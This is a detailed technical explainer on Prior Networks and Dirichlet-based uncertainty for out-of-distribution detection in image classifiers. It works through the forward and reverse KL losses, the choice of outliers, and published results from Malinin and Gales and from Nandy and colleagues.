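$$P(c \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{P(c \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

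The three factors correspond to the three kinds of uncertainty introduced earlier. Distributional uncertainty is now the spread of the distribution over the class probabilities $\mu$. Averaging over $\mu$ gives the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier but discards this spread.

Averaging over all plausible weights is not feasible for a large network. Malinin and Gales therefore use the single set of weights that training produces, and assume that this is good enough with suitable regularisation and enough data. This removes the outer layer from the calculation, so none of their Prior Network results measure model uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues note that fixed weights rule out the usual way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. Running several Prior Networks would restore the outer layer, but would take as much computation as an ensemble.

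### Concentration parameters from logits

A Prior Network needs no new output layer. It exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and uses the result as a concentration parameter, $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. The mean of the Dirichlet is then

$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

This is the ordinary softmax. The earlier logits (4, 1, 0) and (0, −3, −4) therefore give Dirichlets with the same mean and the same cross-entropy loss, but their precisions are 58.3 and 1.07. The precision is also the sum to which inhibited softmax adds its constant.

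The network outputs (34, 34, 34) when its three logits are each about 3.5, and (1, 1, 1) when they are all zero. Any softmax classifier can produce either output, but nothing in ordinary training leads it to produce the first for ambiguous inputs and the second for unfamiliar ones. Ulmer and colleagues likewise call the three shapes idealised and say that the usual training does not encourage them.

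### Four uncertainty scores

Malinin and Gales compute four scores from the Dirichlet, two of which use only its mean. The maximum probability is the largest $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and the entropy of the mean is $-\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$. Both measure total uncertainty, so neither can distinguish (34, 34, 34) from (1, 1, 1).

Mutual information works as in the example of the two disagreeing networks, but the average now runs over all the points in the triangle, weighted by the Dirichlet density. It has an exact formula:

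$$\text{MI} = \underbrace{-\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}}_{\text{entropy of the mean}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big[\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_c+1)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. When the $\alpha_c$ are whole numbers, the difference in square brackets is the sum $1/(\alpha_c+1) + \cdots + 1/\alpha_0$.

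The entropy of the mean is $\ln 3 = 1.0986$ for both (1, 1, 1) and (34, 34, 34). For (1, 1, 1), the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.8333, so the mutual information is 0.265 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For (34, 34, 34), the average entropy is 1/35 + 1/36 + … + 1/102 = 1.0889, so the mutual information is only 0.010 nats. Nearly every point under the sharp peak is close to an even split, so the points differ little from one another.

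The fourth score is differential entropy, which measures how spread out the density is:

$$H = \sum_c \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\big[\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big]$$

Differential entropy is highest for the flat Dirichlet. Unlike the entropy of a list of probabilities, it can be negative, so only comparisons between values are meaningful.

| Score | Clear (100, 1, 1) | Ambiguous (34, 34, 34) | OOD (1, 1, 1) |
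|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.265 |
| Differential entropy | −7.25 | −3.45 | −0.69 |

Mutual information is almost the same for the clear and the ambiguous input. But differential entropy rises with ambiguity, so it partly reflects data uncertainty, as Malinin and Gales acknowledge. All four scores come from one pass through the network, without sampling.

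### Training towards sharp and flat targets

The loss needs a way to measure how far the network's Dirichlet is from the desired one. Malinin and Gales use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, it is the average of $\ln p - \ln q$ over points drawn from $p$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a target with parameters $\beta$ and a network output with parameters $\alpha$, it equals

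$$\text{KL}[\beta \,\|\, \alpha] = \ln\frac{\Gamma(\beta_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0)} + \sum_c \ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_c)}{\Gamma(\beta_c)} + \sum_c(\beta_c-\alpha_c)\big[\psi(\beta_c)-\psi(\beta_0)\big]$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 36.0 nats from (1, 1, 1) to (34, 34, 34), but only 2.8 in the opposite direction. The first figure is large because a flat target has plenty of density near the edges of the triangle, where (34, 34, 34) has almost none. Malinin and Gales use forward KL, the divergence from target to model, which heavily penalises the network for leaving out regions that the target covers.

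The full loss has one part for task data and one for auxiliary outlier data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\,\text{KL}[\beta^{\text{in}} \,\|\, \alpha] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\text{KL}[\beta^{\text{out}} \,\|\, \alpha]$$

The outlier target is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. For an outlier, the loss is 140 nats if the network outputs the Dirichlet (100, 1, 1), 36.0 nats if it outputs (34, 34, 34), and 1.2 nats if it outputs (3, 3, 3). The loss therefore penalises excessive precision even when the class probabilities are equal, which a loss on the class probabilities alone cannot do.

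For task data, the developer chooses a target precision, and the label determines the mean. A mean of exactly (1, 0, 0) would need concentration parameters of zero, which a Dirichlet does not allow, and targets close to it are hard to train on. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha_c$ is

$$\big[\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big] - \big[\psi(\beta_c)-\psi(\beta_0)\big]$$

Each bracket is the average log-probability of class $c$, the first under the network's Dirichlet and the second under the target. For a wrong class in the target (100, 1, 1), this average is −5.2. In (101.98, 0.01, 0.01), which has the same precision, it is about −105, and it goes to minus infinity as the class's parameter approaches zero. A target with wrong-class parameters near zero would therefore produce very large derivatives for those classes.

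Malinin and Gales avoid this with label smoothing, which moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the target mean to each wrong class and leaves $1-(K-1)\varepsilon$ for the correct one. With three classes, a precision of 102 and $\varepsilon = 1/102$, the smoothed target is (100, 1, 1). They also allow an extra cross-entropy term on the task data, which they used for two of their three image classifiers.

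Each task image has one label, so its target is always in a corner, and no training example has the central peak (34, 34, 34) as its target. The network has to learn the central peak from similar images with different labels. Forward KL favours several separate peaks in that case, so Malinin and Gales later replaced it.

### Which outliers each network saw

The loss requires samples of OOD data, but nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs a classifier will meet. Malinin and Gales therefore used a substitute for each task:

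| Task data | Auxiliary outlier data | Target precision | Cross-entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Synthetic images | 1,000 | No |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | Yes |

The synthetic images came from factor analysis, a simple statistical model that generates an image from 50 random numbers. Malinin and Gales increased the variance of these numbers so that the images would fall near the boundary of the digit data.

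CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, but some are close. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) mentions that CIFAR-10 has trucks while CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. A Prior Network trained on these two datasets has to give a sharp Dirichlet to one kind of truck and a flat Dirichlet to the other.

### Results on toy data and photographs

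The first experiment used artificial points from three equidistant Gaussian clusters and a Prior Network with a single hidden layer of 50 units. When the clusters were far apart, entropy and differential entropy were both low around the data and high elsewhere. When Malinin and Gales raised the standard deviation from 1 to 4, the clusters overlapped, and the two measures separated data uncertainty from distributional uncertainty as intended. Entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, whereas differential entropy stayed low throughout the data region and rose outside it.

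For images, they compared the Prior Network with a plain network and with Monte Carlo dropout applied to the plain network. All three used versions of VGG, a standard convolutional design. On MNIST against Omniglot, the Prior Network reached an AUROC of 100.0%, but the plain network already had 98.8% and dropout 99.3%. The results for CIFAR-10 leave more room for comparison:

| OOD data | Plain network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Prior Network, entropy | Prior Network, differential entropy |
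|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (test images) | 87.2 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

*AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, from Malinin and Gales.*

The Prior Network is ahead on every dataset, including three that it never saw in training. But nearly all of the gain comes from using the entropy of its ordinary class probabilities. On SVHN, this entropy beats the plain network's by 7.4 points, and differential entropy adds only another 0.3. Malinin and Gales explain that the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are distinct, so few images are ambiguous enough to be mistaken for OOD ones based on entropy.

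The Prior Network trained on house numbers did even better, with an AUROC of at least 99.8% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, LSUN and TinyImageNet, compared with about 94% on each for the plain network's entropy. However, the Prior Network used CIFAR-10 as its outlier data during training. The other three sets also consist of photographs of objects or scenes, so they are much more similar to those outliers than to house numbers.

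Another test used SEMEION, a small dataset of handwritten digits that fill the whole image, unlike MNIST digits, which have a margin. The AUROC was 99.7% for the Prior Network's differential entropy and 92.9% for the plain network's entropy. The SEMEION images show the digits 0 to 9, so the classifier's labels apply to them. The film reviews in the inhibited softmax tests also fit their classifier's labels.

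### Noisy digits

Malinin and Gales created ambiguous images by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to MNIST images whose pixels ranged from −1 to 1, in both training and evaluation. With this noise, the plain network's entropy hardly separated digits from Omniglot characters, and its AUROC fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The AUROC for mutual information from dropout fell from 99.3% to 79.1%, while the AUROC for the Prior Network's differential entropy fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%.

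This is their best evidence that the Dirichlet adds information, because differential entropy depends on the precision as well as the class probabilities. But the Prior Network's mutual information also depends on the precision, and its AUROC was 22.3%, which means that noisy digits usually had higher mutual information than Omniglot characters. The intended Dirichlet shapes would have given the opposite order. With three classes, mutual information would have been about 0.01 nats for the digits and 0.27 for the characters.

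The network therefore cannot have given most noisy digits a sharp central peak and most Omniglot characters a flat density. Both results would fit better if the noisy digits had a Dirichlet such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose density is concentrated in the corners. Its mutual information, 0.84 nats, is far higher than the flat Dirichlet's, but its differential entropy, −13.0, is far lower. Differential entropy would then still separate the noisy digits from the characters, but not for the reason Malinin and Gales intended.

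### Finding wrong predictions

The four scores can also flag in-distribution images that the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, maximum probability did this best, with an AUROC of 92.2%, and differential entropy did it worst, with 90.9%. This makes sense because whether a prediction is wrong depends on which class gets the highest probability, while differential entropy describes the whole density over class probabilities.

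The Prior Network's results on this task are mixed, although Malinin and Gales report that it consistently beats the other methods. On MNIST, its AUROC was 99.0%, against 98.0% for the plain network and 97.2% for dropout. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly behind both, with 92.2% against 92.4% and 92.5%. Its AUPR was higher on both datasets, at 43.6% against 26.6% for the plain network on MNIST and 52.7% against 48.7% on CIFAR-10.

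But the Prior Network also made more mistakes than the plain network, with error rates of 0.6% versus 0.4% on MNIST and 8.5% versus 8.0% on CIFAR-10. AUPR depends on the share of positives, which here are wrong predictions, and on MNIST that share was about 50% higher for the Prior Network. The AUPR figures are therefore not directly comparable, and part of the Prior Network's lead may come from its additional errors.

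### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS accepted Malinin and Gales's paper and published three reviews of it. The first reviewer wrote that the experiments were simple and lacked controls. The Gaussian experiment had no baseline, the baselines for MNIST against Omniglot already scored very high, and no error bars showed whether the remaining difference was real. The second reviewer called the data quite trivial and asked for results on a dataset like CIFAR-10.

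The published paper includes CIFAR-10 results, which answers the second reviewer. It still reports single figures without error bars. This matters less for the gaps of 3 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 than for the one-point gaps on MNIST, but it leaves the differences of 0.1 to 0.3 between the Prior Network's own scores unsupported.

The first reviewer also objected to the Bayesian framing. The paper introduces three layers of uncertainty and then fixes the weights, which removes the outer layer. According to the reviewer, this leaves a softmax network with an extra training task, adapted from an earlier paper by Malinin and colleagues. The objection is a fair description of the computation, but it does not affect the detection results, which depend on whether the scores separate the inputs.

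### Is the comparison with plain networks fair?

Unlike the plain network and the dropout baseline, the Prior Network for CIFAR-10 also trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales discuss earlier classifiers that learn to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for outliers, but they do not include one in their tables. The CIFAR-10 Prior Network also trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 45 and used less dropout.

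Hendrycks and colleagues tested how much training on outliers helps without a Dirichlet. Their method, outlier exposure, keeps the ordinary softmax and adds a loss term that rewards equal class probabilities on outliers. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier for ten epochs, using photographs from the web as outliers after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. The average AUROC of the maximum probability rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on OOD datasets that the network had not seen. Their networks, outliers and test sets differ from those of Malinin and Gales, so the two methods can't be ranked by comparing their results, but training on outliers can produce gains of this size without a Dirichlet.

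Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) directly compared outlier exposure with the 2018 Prior Network loss in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with each method, using the same CIFAR-100 outliers. They also trained a two-class detector that distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images but does not classify the objects in them.

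| OOD data | Plain softmax | Softmax with outlier exposure | 2018 Prior Network loss | Two-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 89.5 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 99.0 |
| LSUN | 91.0 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 98.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 90.0 | 98.2 | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| Textures | 89.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

*AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, from Nandy and colleagues. The two softmax columns use entropy and the Prior Network column uses differential entropy.*

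With the same outliers, the ordinary softmax beat the 2018 loss on all four datasets. Nandy and colleagues had trouble training the Prior Network, which needed a different optimiser and reached only 88.3% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for outlier exposure. A better-trained Prior Network might have scored higher. However, the AUROC of the one they trained was 93.7% on TinyImageNet and 94.9% on LSUN, close to the 94.6% that Malinin and Gales reported for each, so the training problems do not seem to have hurt its outlier detection much.

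The comparison in the 2018 paper is therefore fair for a developer who has a plain network and wants to know whether a Prior Network with extra data would detect more out-of-distribution inputs. It does not isolate the effect of the Dirichlet, because the loss and the data changed together, and later results suggest that the data account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10.

The noisy digits are a partial exception, since an ambiguous digit and an unfamiliar character can both get equal class probabilities. Outlier exposure should therefore have the same difficulty with them as any other score based on the mean. A two-class detector should avoid this problem because it doesn't have to decide which digit an image shows. Malinin and Gales did not test such a detector, so the experiment supports training with outliers on ambiguous data but does not show that a Dirichlet is necessary.

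### Dependence on the choice of outliers

The third NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the method assumes someone has specified the OOD data, although what counts as OOD depends on the application. For a speech recogniser, it could be another language, an unknown word or a new kind of background noise. Training on one of these might help little in detecting the others. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described Prior Networks as dependent on how well the auxiliary outliers represent the inputs that arrive in use.

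The two-class detector's performance can vary greatly with the choice of datasets. When Nandy and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the task and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, instead of the reverse, its AUROC fell from 99.0% to 84.8% on TinyImageNet and from 99.7% to 65.4% on textures. The detector had learned to tell two particular datasets apart, and new outliers did not always resemble the ones it had learned to reject.

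More varied training outliers improve detection, but the gain levels off. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, its average AUPR was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively. Using task images with added noise as outliers did not help the network detect new kinds of input, because it memorised the noise pattern. Synthetic outliers succeeded on MNIST but may therefore fail on photographs, and Malinin and Gales left generating outliers for complex data to future research.

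How closely the training outliers resemble the task data also matters. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), CIFAR-100 classifiers detected TinyImageNet images best after training with outliers chosen to be close to CIFAR-100. Training with outlier images of house numbers helped least, but was still better than training with no outliers.

Results conflict on whether CIFAR-10 is a useful outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues found hardly any improvement over the baseline, but Nandy and colleagues found that outlier exposure with this pair raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 71.4% to 91.2%. How much a network gains from outliers evidently depends on more than the choice of datasets.

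Photographs of other objects are easy to find, but developers in more specialised fields may have no obvious source of outliers. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), which applies a Prior Network to malware, lists the need for OOD data as one of the challenges of training the network.

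## Changing the Prior Network's loss: reverse KL and a wider gap

In the 2018 noisy-digit test, the Prior Network gave familiar digits a higher mutual information than unfamiliar characters, the opposite of what was intended. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) identified a flaw in the forward KL loss that can produce this order, and fixed it by swapping the two distributions in the divergence. Nandy, Hsu and Lee later argued that the new loss still leaves ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs too close together.

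### Two labels for the same kind of input

The target Dirichlet for a training image depends only on the image's label. In the 2019 version, every wrong class gets a concentration parameter of 1, and the correct class gets 1 plus a strength chosen by the developer. With three classes and a strength of 100, the target is (101, 1, 1) for an image labelled class 1 and (1, 101, 1) for one labelled class 2.

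Suppose an input is equally likely to be class 1 or class 2, like a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. The training set contains similar scrawls, half with each label. A Prior Network should give them a single sharp peak midway between the two corners. But averaging the forward KL loss over both labels amounts to measuring the divergence from a half-and-half mixture of the two targets, which has a peak in each corner and almost nothing in between.

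Forward KL penalises gaps in coverage, so the network has to cover both corners. A single Dirichlet can do this only if its parameters fall below 1, which moves the density to the edges and corners of the triangle. The best-fitting Dirichlet matches the mixture's average log-probabilities, which are −2.61 for each of the first two classes and −5.21 for the third. Its parameters are about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), giving a precision of 0.73, compared with 103 for each target.

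| Dirichlet | Precision | Probability of class 3 | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input, forward KL (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.62 | −4.3 |
| Ambiguous input, reverse KL (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −5.2 |
| Outlier target (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

With forward KL, the ambiguous input has more than twice the mutual information of an outlier, so a detector using this score would flag the wrong one. Differential entropy still ranks the two correctly. The noisy digits showed the same pattern in 2018. Forward KL also distorts the class probabilities, giving 23% to class 3 although no scrawl of this kind has that label.

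### Averaging the parameters

Reverse KL takes its average over points drawn from the network's Dirichlet instead of the target:

$$\text{KL}[\alpha \,\|\, \beta] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\ln \text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) - \ln \text{Dir}(\mu \mid \beta)\big]$$

The target $\beta$ appears only through the logarithm of its density, so averaging the loss over labels averages these logarithms. For a Dirichlet, the logarithm is $\sum_c (\beta_c - 1)\ln\mu_c$ plus a constant. It equals $100\ln\mu_1$ for the target (101, 1, 1) and $100\ln\mu_2$ for (1, 101, 1), leaving out the constants. The average is $50\ln\mu_1 + 50\ln\mu_2$, which belongs to the Dirichlet (51, 51, 1). In general, the combined target is

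$$\bar\beta = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\beta^{(c)}$$

where $\beta^{(c)}$ is the target for label $c$. The combined target always has a single peak when the strength is this high, and its precision is 103 however the labels divide.

The reverse KL loss compares the network with each label's target separately and then averages the results, so the peak ends up between the corners. If the loss compared the network with the two-peaked mixture of those targets, the network would fit only one peak, as reverse KL is known to do.

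Malinin and Gales also show that the new loss is approximately the ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by the strength, plus a term that drives the precision towards the sum of the strength and the number of classes. Because the new loss already contains a classification loss, they could drop the extra cross-entropy term from 2018.

The target for outliers is still the flat Dirichlet, whose density is the same everywhere, so minimising reverse KL maximises the differential entropy of the network's output. Where task images and outliers overlap, the loss also averages their target parameters. If an input is equally likely to be an outlier or an image of class 1, the combined target is (51, 1, 1). Giving the outlier loss ten times the weight changes the target to about (10, 1, 1), so this weight determines how quickly precision falls at the edge of the task data. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty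 Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, Malinin (2019) found that reverse KL needed a weight of ten even on toy data.

### Three overlapping clusters

To test the argument, Malinin and Gales trained networks with each loss on the overlapping clusters from their 2018 paper, with outliers in a thin shell around them. With forward KL, estimated data uncertainty was the same throughout the task region, although only parts of it are ambiguous. Mutual information was higher along class boundaries than outside the data, as the worked example would suggest. With reverse KL, data uncertainty was highest where the clusters overlapped, and mutual information was low inside the data and high outside.

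With both losses, differential entropy was low inside the data and high outside it. But with reverse KL it also rose where the classes overlapped, so it measured total uncertainty more than unfamiliarity. A developer who changes the loss may need to change the score too.

Malinin cautions that toy data make it possible to choose ideal outliers, and that the two losses may behave differently on real datasets.

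### Classification errors

For images, Malinin and Gales trained five VGG-16 networks with each loss and used no additional losses. They compared these networks with five plain ones, taken both individually and as an ensemble.

| Dataset | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
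| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

*Classification error in percent, from Malinin and Gales.*

Training with forward KL nearly doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10. The 2018 Prior Network's error rate there was only 8.5%, probably because its cross-entropy term compensated for much of the flaw. The paper gives no forward KL results for the two datasets with 100 or more classes, where it describes this loss as difficult to train. The network trained with reverse KL made slightly fewer errors than the plain network on both datasets, but more than the ensemble.

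Nandy and colleagues did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. Their reverse KL networks classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% for plain networks. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.1% and 72.3%. They could train the Prior Networks only with the Adam optimiser, but they trained the plain CIFAR-10 networks with stochastic gradient descent, so the optimiser may explain part of the larger gap on CIFAR-10. All their CIFAR-100 networks used Adam.

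Reverse KL also made the network's mistakes harder to detect. In Malinin's tests on CIFAR-10, detecting wrong predictions by maximum class probability gave an AUPR of 40.5%, compared with 48.2% for a plain network. AUPR depends on the error rate, but the two networks' error rates were similar (7.5% and 8.0%), so they explain little of the difference. Nandy and colleagues found the same weakness using AUROC, which was 89.6% against 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% against 86.8% on CIFAR-100.

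### Detecting out-of-distribution images

Malinin and Gales used mutual information as the uncertainty score for every method. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, and the CIFAR-100 networks with TinyImageNet images as outliers. They trained the ensemble without outliers.

| Task data | Training outliers | OOD test data | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
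| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

*AUROC in percent, from Malinin and Gales. Only the Prior Networks trained on outliers.*

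On CIFAR-10, reverse KL beat forward KL by 3 to 4 points on scenes and objects. The difference on house numbers was smaller than the variation between training runs.

When Nandy and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same CIFAR-100 outliers, the choice of loss mattered much more. On TinyImageNet, the forward KL network had an AUROC of 73.3% with mutual information and 93.7% with differential entropy. The reverse KL network had 97.8% and 97.7%. These results fit the flaw that Malinin and Gales described, which should damage mutual information more than differential entropy. It is unclear why the original forward KL networks did so much better with mutual information, at 92.4%.

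Reverse KL also removes most of the Prior Network's earlier disadvantage against outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. The Prior Network is now about half a point behind on TinyImageNet and slightly ahead on LSUN. For CIFAR-10, fixing the Dirichlet loss mainly brought the Prior Network level with an ordinary softmax trained on the same outliers.

The NeurIPS reviews of *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) also mix praise and doubt. The second reviewer found the analysis compelling but was not convinced that the method beats existing detectors, because the paper compared it only with the authors' own implementations, not with published detection results. The reviewer also noted that the plain network's 8.0% error on CIFAR-10 was twice that of a wide residual network, a stronger standard design.

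### Why CIFAR-100 networks missed CIFAR-10

The AUROC of 57.8% is barely better than guessing and almost 19 points below the ensemble's, which was trained without outliers. Yet the same Prior Networks separated CIFAR-100 from LSUN perfectly.

Malinin and Gales attribute the failure to the classifier and its outlier data, not to the reverse KL loss. They think a more accurate classifier would better capture what is in-distribution, and a more suitable outlier set would contrast with it more clearly.

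Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the gap to the ensemble, since the error rates were close, at 28.1% and 26.9%. The choice of training outliers is a more plausible explanation. According to Malinin, these should lie close to the edge of the task data, so that the network learns a tight boundary around it. CIFAR-10 photographs resemble CIFAR-100 photographs in style, probably more than TinyImageNet images do. A network can therefore learn to reject TinyImageNet with a loose boundary that leaves CIFAR-10 inside.

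The perfect score on LSUN may have the same cause. Malinin shrank the TinyImageNet images from 64×64 to 32×32 pixels, and LSUN images of that size also come from larger photographs. If both sets carry traces of resizing, a network that has learned to reject one will easily reject the other, whatever the images show. The loss alone does not explain the perfect score, because Nandy and colleagues got an AUROC of 89.3% on LSUN when they trained CIFAR-100 networks with reverse KL and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

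Neither paper tests the explanation directly. Malinin and Gales used only one outlier set for CIFAR-100, and Nandy and colleagues could not use CIFAR-10 as an unfamiliar test set because they trained on its images. A direct test would keep the loss fixed, vary the outlier set and measure detection of CIFAR-10 each time.

*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes using a substitute dataset for the unknown outliers as a standard solution. The CIFAR-100 results show that testing with such a substitute can mislead, because a developer who checked only LSUN would have concluded that the detector was perfect.

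### Ambiguous inputs with many classes

Reverse KL keeps the target precision constant and divides it among the plausible classes. With three classes, this leaves a wide gap between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. The flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar inputs has about 27 times the mutual information of (34, 34, 34), the Dirichlet for an input that is equally likely to belong to any of the three classes.

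With 100 classes and the same strength, an input that could be any of them gets a parameter of only 2 per class, compared with 1 for the flat Dirichlet. The mutual information is 0.23 for the ambiguous input and 0.42 for the flat Dirichlet. The ratio between these values has fallen from about 27 to less than 2, even though the network has reached its target exactly in both cases. Few images could belong to any of 100 classes, so this is an extreme case, but ambiguity between some of the classes moves the target in the same direction.

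Nandy and colleagues argue that real networks also give lower precision to the familiar images they misclassify. On CIFAR-10, the precision of a reverse KL network separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 88.7%. If precision reflected only how unfamiliar an input is, this figure should be closer to 50%, because all these images come from the task data. Low precision can therefore mean that the image is hard or unfamiliar.

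### Concentration parameters below one

Nandy and colleagues widen the gap by training the network to give outliers a Dirichlet like (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with nearly all its density in the corners, instead of a flat one. This Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.84. Without this change, a network might give a misclassified image (10, 10, 10) and an outlier (3, 3, 3), whose mutual information is 0.03 and 0.1. Forward KL had produced a similar shape for ambiguous inputs, which was a flaw, but here the network should produce it only for outliers.

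The new shape's advantage is that it is easier to detect than the flat Dirichlet, but it is harder to interpret as a belief about the input. Density in the corners means the image clearly belongs to one of the classes, though the network cannot tell which. A house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles belongs to none of its classes. The flat Dirichlet does not describe that situation either, but it does treat all class probabilities as equally plausible.

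Setting the reverse KL target for outliers to 0.1 per class does not achieve this. Nandy and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, and the AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 83.8% to 80.4%. For targets below 1, part of the loss raises the precision while lowering the individual parameters. These conflict because the precision is the sum of the parameters, and the networks often gave outliers some parameters above 1 and others below.

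They therefore replaced the KL divergence with ordinary cross-entropy and a separate term for the logits. For task images with the correct class $t$, and for outliers, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = -\ln p_t - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_c \sigma(z_c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ln p_c - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_c \sigma(z_c)$$

Here $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, and the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1 as the logit increases. The first term of each loss trains the class probabilities to match the label on task images and to be equal on outliers. With a positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ and a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, the second term pushes the logits up on task images and down on outliers. The concentration parameters are still the exponentiated logits, so a negative logit gives a parameter below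 1.

In the experiments, $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ was 0.5, and $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ was −0.4 for ten classes. If all ten logits of an outlier are 0, the second term adds 0.2 to the loss. If they are all −5, each concentration parameter is 0.007 and the term adds only 0.003. The first term is the same in both cases because the class probabilities are equal. Lowering the logits much further barely reduces the loss, since the sigmoid is already close to zero. When Nandy and colleagues used the precision itself in place of the sigmoids, the term had no upper limit and the training loss stopped being a valid number.

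With both $\lambda$ values at zero, this is exactly the outlier exposure loss, so comparing the two shows what controlling the logit level adds.

### What the wider gap gains

Nandy and colleagues again used CIFAR-100 as the outliers for CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100 networks. For TinyImageNet networks, they used 25,000 random images from ImageNet, the much larger collection from which TinyImageNet comes. They also trained a version with a positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, which keeps the parameters for outliers above 1.

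| Task data | OOD test data | Outlier exposure | Reverse KL | New loss, outliers above 1 | New loss, outliers below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.3 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects) | 81.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 91.2 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 93.7 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
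| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 81.2 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
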